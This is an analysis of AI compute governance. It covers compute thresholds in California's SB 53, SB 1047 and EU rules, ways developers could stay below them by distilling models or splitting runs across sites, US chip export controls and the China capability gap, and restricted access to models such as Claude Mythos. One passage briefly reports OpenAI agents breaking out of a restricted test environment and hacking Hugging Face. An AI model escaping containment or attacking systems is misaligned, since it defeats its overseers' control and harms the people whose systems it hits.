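Distillation can save more compute, but the claimed tenfold saving is probably too high as a general rule for language models. Some of the examples behind it compare a small model's size or compute with its teacher's without showing that the two are equally capable. In an experiment that held performance equal, the best distilled models used 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving. The larger savings at equal performance come from reinforcement learning, where agents that learned from earlier agents matched them with roughly a tenth of the training.

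A company could also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it internal and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the rules cover the smaller model whenever its teacher is above the threshold. The regulator would have to know that the teacher exists, which is harder if it belongs to another company. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. On a plain reading, this includes the compute used to run the teacher to generate that data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

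The fix for compute used to run a model is the hardest to apply. Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raises that a thousandfold, to 10^14, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if it had taken about 100 times more training compute, or 10^26 FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold. But users often decide how long a model runs, and they do so after its release. The regulator would lose the main advantage of training compute, which is that the developer knows the number in advance. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that many developers would avoid regulation this way, because it makes every request more expensive.

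The savings in the table are rough estimates, drawn from experiments that were mostly about something else. Pistillo and Villalobos also consider each technique separately, but a developer can combine them. If expansion saved 50% and distillation 60%, and the savings multiplied, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 2 × 10^25. A regulator would then need to know a model's full history to determine which threshold applied.

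Even with all these fixes, a law would go out of date. The law firm Cravath (2026) gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to only a few specialised parts of the network. Several developers say this design greatly reduces their computing costs. They would want it even without a threshold, so it makes little sense to treat the design as a loophole.

### Splitting a run across several sites

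A developer can also spread one training run over many data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several of its own. Splitting a run doesn't lower its total compute. It is evasion if the developer does it to hide how large the run is, but not if the developer does it because no single site has enough electricity and reports the whole run.

Hyperdimensional describes how a developer might have avoided the customer checks in SB 1047, which would have made data centres identify a customer only if the customer used enough compute to train a covered model. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP could divide it among four data centres, each of which would handle only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Transformer answers that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. This argument is reasonable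 for a large American company but weaker for a foreign government, and it becomes less reassuring as strong models get cheaper to train.

Communication between sites is the main technical obstacle. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different text, and the sites then combine their updates. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter. Each site must send 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If one training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after each step, the chips are idle 94% of the time.

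The sites can spend less time waiting by communicating less often. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, they wait only about 3% of the time. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) works roughly like this. In its original experiments, eight groups of chips did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and with more sites or longer gaps, the combined model may learn less from the same number of operations.

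Publicly known training runs on scattered machines have so far been much smaller than frontier runs. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is less than a thousandth of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But it was more than a third of the compute Magic needed in 2026 to match the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic's recipe might not work over slow connections, but it shows that a scattered run does not have to reach the threshold to matter.

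One proposed answer is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameters and the records used to update them. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes at each site that holds a full copy. A cluster limited to 640 gigabytes, the memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips, could train a copy of at most about 40 billion parameters. To train a larger model, the developer would have to split each copy between clusters that communicate during every step, which would make it much harder to keep the delays caused by distance from slowing the training.

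This limit would make large models harder to train in secret, but it would not stop a developer from training a very good small one. Number formats that use less memory would also weaken the limit, and inspectors would still need to know where the chips are.

Monitoring also has gaps. Ansari discusses having cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning as the total approaches a threshold, but a customer can divide the work among several companies or countries. Software that recognises AI training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread out. Chips that count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy in sufficient numbers.

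backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute bad news for international AI agreements that depend on checking compute. The post's example is Plan A, a proposal to publish new training methods and monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need fewer chips, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods cut compute by a factor of three, in which case an equally good model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

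### The rules in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state said this one did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

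The Chinese news site ITHome reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss some strong models, and that relying on it alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. If he is right, SB 1047 might have missed the incident too, because that bill used the same figure and added a minimum cost. But a lower threshold would not necessarily have made OpenAI report the attack, because SB 53 also defines which kinds of harm or deception count as a critical incident.

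SB 53 requires a public report for a new model only if the model is above 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below that threshold, so Anthropic can choose whether to publish reports for them. The safety framework that the law requires of large developers also applies to their models above the threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and will have the same gap. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it.

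Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its training runs to escape these laws. It had commercial reasons to train efficiently and has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold, so the threshold looks outdated rather than evaded. McCandlish says Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. Thezvi's *AI #173* reviewed Anthropic's policy proposals that month and described the duties it suggested for developers as worthwhile but not ambitious.

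McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their figures. For example, a rival's model might have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and already be above the current threshold, while a Claude model of the same quality might have taken 5 × 10^25 and would be covered by the law only after the change.

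But better methods would soon cancel out a tenfold cut. McCandlish also thinks that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on training methods. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a different trigger based on characteristics of the company, such as whether it spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change too quickly for lawmakers to write rules for each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

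They mainly argue that much of the danger now comes from companies combining several models with tools and other software, then using a lot of compute to run them, rather than from any single model. Some risks don't depend on a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging an internal safety system or a company failing to protect a secret training method. A law that covers the whole company can address these risks.

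Company-wide rules would also remove most of the benefit of staying below legal thresholds. A large developer would have the same duties however it expanded, distilled or ran its models. The law would cover the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP and a powerful teacher model that a company never released.

A company could try to stay below a threshold by splitting into several legal entities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. It leaves joint training by many volunteers or organisations to more detailed standards.

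Small companies with very efficient methods are a bigger problem. Magic spent about $4 million on its largest run, far too little to trigger a law aimed at companies that spend hundreds of millions, and the run would also be well below a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Both kinds of law rely on dangerous models being expensive to make, and neither works well once they no longer are.

California's SB 53 combines a revenue threshold with a compute threshold. It gives extra duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but only if they have also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer can still avoid those duties by staying below the compute threshold. A threshold based on research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan give as an example, would also cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. Anthropic has said that requirements should apply only to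 established developers of the most capable models, to avoid burdening startups.

A compute threshold would still be useful alongside such a law because it can alert a regulator to a very large training run by a company that nobody was watching, before the model exists. Transformer's article suggests also counting the compute used for RL, or even for running the model, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining the threshold with capability tests or the number of users. These additions matter because a regulator can reasonably look more closely at a model above the threshold, but can't assume that a model below it is safe.

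California has yet to settle which companies its rules should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, lists that choice among the decisions that will shape the law for years. In November, an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and allowing the government to limit the use of AI to design AI (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Rules like these could apply to a company's research even if every model it released was below 10^25 FLOP.

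## Chip export controls: what happened to developers with less compute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Chinese developers still build the same kind of system as OpenAI and Anthropic, pretraining models on text and then improving them with RL, but with far less compute. No government has capped the compute of a leading developer, so the export controls are the closest real case to a compute cap. Four years on, the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones, and much of the debate is about why the gap isn't larger.

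### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the original controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to the agency's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that a year later the agency began restricting chips by performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, instead of by the speed at which they exchange data. The agency also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop sellers routing chips through third parties. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

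In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* described a draft that would have limited each of those countries to the equivalent of about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

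The Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier controls. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then limited H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Since January 2026, American companies have been able to apply for permission to sell China the H200, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

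Throughout these years, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export agency had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit also applies to chips already installed and to separate data centres that share a workload.

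The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, those chips together perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second and would need just over two years to reach 10^26 FLOP. In little more than a day, they could perform as many operations as Magic used in its run that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach full speed, so the limit rules out the largest training runs, but it still leaves room for small, efficient ones.

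It is too early to see the rule's full effect. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). WilmerHale also questions whether Congress gave the agency authority for everything in the rule.

### The compute gap and the capability gap

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the same peak speed as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI reached this figure by measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images, working out how much power the site could use, and estimating the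 number of chips from Huawei's sales. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a site using Huawei's chips would deliver about 40% as much compute as one using Nvidia's with the same power supply.

Even 7% is a lot of compute. At full speed, Horinger would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a week, or in three weeks at a third of that speed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less. If Huawei's chips ran reliably for that long, a developer with the whole site to itself could complete a run of that size. It would have much more trouble finding enough compute for its other work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. They also need chips to serve customers.

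Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap between leading developers is wider. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

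Researchers usually express the capability gap in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward-looking because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

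On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap varying between four and 14. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, between OpenAI's older o1 and o3. Earlier that year, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models by the end of 2025, but it did not do so on this index.

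Other measurements differ on the size of the gap and whether it is shrinking. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites an analysis in which Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Developers training their models towards well-known tests would explain the difference. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates the gap at six to seven months. Its author would add about two more because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

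### What the lag would be without American models to learn from

Having one-sixteenth of the compute would normally put a developer more than seven months behind. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that 16 times as much compute should give a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. IFP estimates that distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of American models without permission, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

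Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months if all are worth the same amount of time. The 6.5 months from distillation then equal two doublings, equivalent to quadrupling Chinese developers' compute. The table uses the same arithmetic to show how much depends on that factor.

| Assumed gain from distillation | Compute gap that remains | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months |
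| 2 times | 8 times | 9.8 months |
| 4 times (IFP's estimate) | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 months |

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a separate review of the evidence, Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably saves several times the compute but not ten times, which fits a factor of around four. It describes the evidence as patchy. It notes that the open model Olmo 3 beat the best models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from and do only slightly worse on many tests, though they fall further behind on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

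ChinaTalk suspects that following the Americans, which gives Chinese developers cheaper data and borrowed ideas among other gains, shortens the gap by a little more than 6.5 months. Adding that to the present gap gives its figure of 13 to 14 months for the gap without those gains. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though he puts the current gap at three to six months.

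These estimates depend on one another more than they seem to. The 13-month lag is inferred from past trends rather than observed, and IFP estimated the effect of distillation from only a few experiments. If private tests are the better guide and the current gap is nine months, either distillation narrows the gap less than IFP thinks or the compute disadvantage widens it more.

Epoch AI gives little weight to the rival explanation that a chip shortage has made Chinese researchers better at saving compute. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and pay more for researchers, and they developed many of the biggest advances, including the modern Transformer-based language model and reasoning models. They can also adopt Chinese improvements, especially when the models are open, and an improvement that both sides adopt doesn't change the sixteenfold gap in compute.

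### Copying, smuggling and renting

Chinese developers have reduced the effect of the controls partly by obtaining more compute than the rules were meant to allow and partly by needing less of it. Distillation reduces the compute they need, and they use it on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had linked more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

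American companies increasingly find new abilities through RL, which uses a lot of compute on failed attempts. A developer that trains on the successful outputs avoids most of that compute. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But small models can learn only a limited amount this way. Epoch AI reports that, among models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. To build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, a developer still needs to run its own large-scale RL.

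OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already sell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Programming ability is especially hard to protect because customers can see each action a model takes when it edits files and runs tests on their machines. A rival can train on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and add its own reinforcement learning.

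Published methods also spread quickly. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. A developer that knows an approach works doesn't have to spend resources testing the ones that don't. It still has to work out the details and complete its own training run, and the leading developer keeps improving in the meantime.

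Developers also buy RL environments, which are automatically scored tasks that models practise on. According to ChinaTalk, leading American companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and suppliers often sell them more widely and at much lower prices a few months later. A developer that waits can get the same training for less and spend the savings on chips. In another ChinaTalk article, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes that China's industry for such data is at a very early stage.

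*Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI scaled this up to about 530,000 to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that the authorities and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggled chips, which is a big reason the interval is so wide. The second estimate, about 700,000, comes from reports of how many dealers were selling restricted chips inside China and how much each sold. Epoch AI gave the first estimate more weight because it rests on more documented cases.

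Some companies have rented on a larger scale. Zhipu and MiniMax together spent about 11 billion yuan over three years, nearly half of it on rented computing power, according to Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs*. Not all of that computing power was rented abroad. IFP, as reported by ServerNews, puts Chinese companies' rented foreign compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million.

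Based on IFP's relation between compute and time, losing the rented share would add only a little over a month to the average Chinese lag. Losing a third of all compute, roughly the share that smuggling supplied in 2025, would add about two months. Distillation reduces the lag by three times that much. The national average doesn't show how losing rented compute would affect a company that rents most of its chips.

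### Signs that the controls bind

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person also said that computing capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall, and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* cites a report that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

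These are anonymous predictions about a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, and the new rule allows licences case by case. Zhipu has already missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One source blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay and said the compute rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation disrupts the later training behind intermediate releases, while losing rented compute disrupts the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

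Shortages appeared earlier in the compute used to run models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that in 2025 Moonshot publicly admitted its new Kimi K2 was very slow, and usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common across Chinese services. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model that August because it had failed to train it on Huawei's chips. In early 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap with the United States might be widening.

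Some of the compute gap would exist without any controls. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially startups, were also short of capital. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they would buy fewer than the two US companies.

### Efficiency and domestic chips

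Scarce compute has given Chinese developers a strong reason to use it efficiently, and some of their work has lasting value. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research on efficient models, citing DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

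Not every Chinese developer wants to rely on copying. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. *The Imitation Trap* cites Chinese press reports that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leader but would make it hard to overtake them. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

Domestic chips are improving too. DeepSeek plans a large Huawei chip order for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Earlier reports described a one-gigawatt site that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is accurate,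 Chinese hardware can now support large training runs of the kind DeepSeek could not complete in 2025.

Producing enough chips is the harder problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In an analysis of Huawei's supply chain, it forecasts that the figure will be about 1% in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory, because Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. The 2024 controls on memory therefore also hold back the domestic chips that were supposed to replace Nvidia's.

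A change in American policy could matter more than any of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs near the level of leading Western developers.

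### Weaker models and wider access

All these comparisons measure how many tasks a model can do, so they can't show whether Chinese models misbehave less because their developers had fewer chips. It would also be hard to isolate the effect of compute by comparing Chinese and American models, because the companies use different data, rewards and safety training.

The chip shortage may have made the models easier to misuse. Mint's article argues that limited access to chips helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models' parameters. A company without enough chips to serve every customer can let foreign hosting firms do it, since they can buy chips that the company can't. But once the parameters are public, the developer can't control how people use the model. Anthropic says Chinese companies have been releasing models close to the frontier without guardrails against misuse. It competes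 with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. But even if the models are further behind than Anthropic says, a capability that reaches the public six months late can do as much harm as one that arrives on time, unless people have used the delay to prepare.

### Why a worldwide cap could bind harder

Export controls restrict only some developers, who can still learn from the models of unrestricted developers, including models they lacked the compute to develop themselves. If the same cap applied to every developer, there would be no much larger, permitted model to learn from. By IFP's figures, distillation from American models cancels half of the expected lag, so a cap on everyone would probably slow a Chinese developer more than its present progress suggests.

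ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to a slowdown in the United States alone. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to distil it, so Chinese progress would slow too. But ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American companies' compute to shrink their lead.

Export controls also differ from a fixed cap because they did not stop Chinese compute from growing. IFP, which was urging Washington to restrict foreign rentals, expected the total available to Chinese companies to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. A follower whose compute grows as fast as the leader's can improve just as quickly and stay the same number of months behind. The seven-month lag therefore measures the effect of having less compute than a rival, and provides little evidence of how fast anyone would improve if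 compute stopped growing.

Secret training runs and better methods would also weaken a worldwide cap. Trailing developers could still copy the strongest models built before the cap, so they might close much of the present gap before running out of better models to learn from.

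## Restricted access to models: what it prevents and what it does not

Export controls keep chips away from companies that would use them to train models. Developers and governments can also restrict access to a finished model, but this leaves its skills and propensities unchanged.

Access restrictions can apply to the public, to selected outside organisations, or to the company's own staff and the AI agents they run on its computers. The public includes anyone who could otherwise open an account or download the model. Selected organisations, such as security firms and software developers, may get access earlier or on stricter terms. The restrictions of 2026 mostly kept out the public, and sometimes outside organisations too. They seldom limited what a model did inside the company that built it.

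### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave access to a handful of companies that run critical infrastructure, and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The blog Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that doing so had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

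The next restriction came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person access to them. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government cited security concerns (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic then switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, including Americans (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). It probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

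Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a statement included in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it restored access on 1 July.

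OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The government had some grounds for caution, since GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result of any model on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed Anthropic's most recent hold, a pause on the general release of new frontier models. He wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches adds that the hold covers some newer models and will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Customers could still use Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier.

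### What holding a model back can achieve

The most direct benefit of restricting access is less misuse, because criminals can't get help from a model they can't reach. The June order was blunt because it took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from everyone who might have used it to defend a network, as well as from possible attackers. A staged release like Project Glasswing can give defenders the model first.

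Defenders' head start ends when attackers get the same model or an equally good one. Suppose a developer holds a model back for four months, and an equivalent that anyone can use appears after six. Defenders then have four months to prepare. If the developer extended the hold to ten months, defenders would have only six, because attackers would switch to the equivalent. After the sixth month, the hold would mainly affect people who obey the rules.

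The head start also depends on keeping the model secure. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Every partner organisation adds employees and accounts that an intruder could exploit. Still, a small group of intruders can do less with a model than the millions of people who might use it after a general release.

Holding back a model can also slow rivals that would train on its outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that longer delays before release will preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it. But this would not slow capability growth inside the leading companies, which could keep training and using better models. Rivals could also still learn without access to the model, for example by reading published research, hearing about new techniques from other researchers, or stealing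 a model's parameters.

Holding a model back puts the developer at a disadvantage, so voluntary holds tend to be short. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that rivals can use each week of delay to attract customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections.

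Critics also object to leaving the decision to the companies. No regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, and another developer might have released it. Karpf (2026) grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down. Government control has problems too. The restriction ordered in June took effect at once, applied to one company, and ended less than three weeks later.

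### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models are the main limit on what restricting access can achieve. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them. Several groups have measured how far these models lag behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners.

AISI tested models' hacking ability, and The Decoder reports the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that Epoch AI built to measure the same ability. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated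 how many days behind two recent models were on 3 December.

| What was compared | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | The Decoder |
| Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | About 7 months | The Decoder |
| Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Length of task completed | Best open models | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
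| Frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Frontier scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

The longer lag on network attacks may be the most relevant to serious misuse, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. The tests can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skills or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

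Ergo, which anyone could download by December, lagged the frontier by 177 days. It therefore scored about as well as the best public models had in early June, just before the government ordered the restrictions on Mythos and Fable. That doesn't show that Ergo is as good at hacking as Mythos 5, since the lag can differ between skills.

It is harder to estimate when open models would match a model that its developer has held back. Anthropic had Mythos by February and held it until June. If open-weight developers could catch up within four to seven months of February without access to Mythos, they would have an equivalent between June and September, and the hold would use up most of the time available to defenders. If they needed access first, the four to seven months would start in June, and they would catch up between October and January. The true date probably lies between these extremes,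 because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and partly on their own work.

Hardware requirements further delay the spread of models to individuals. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up with at least 64 AI chips for running it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. Someone without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run the larger model, but the host can refuse the customer or watch for misuse. A well-funded criminal group could avoid these controls by buying or renting enough chips to run the model itself.

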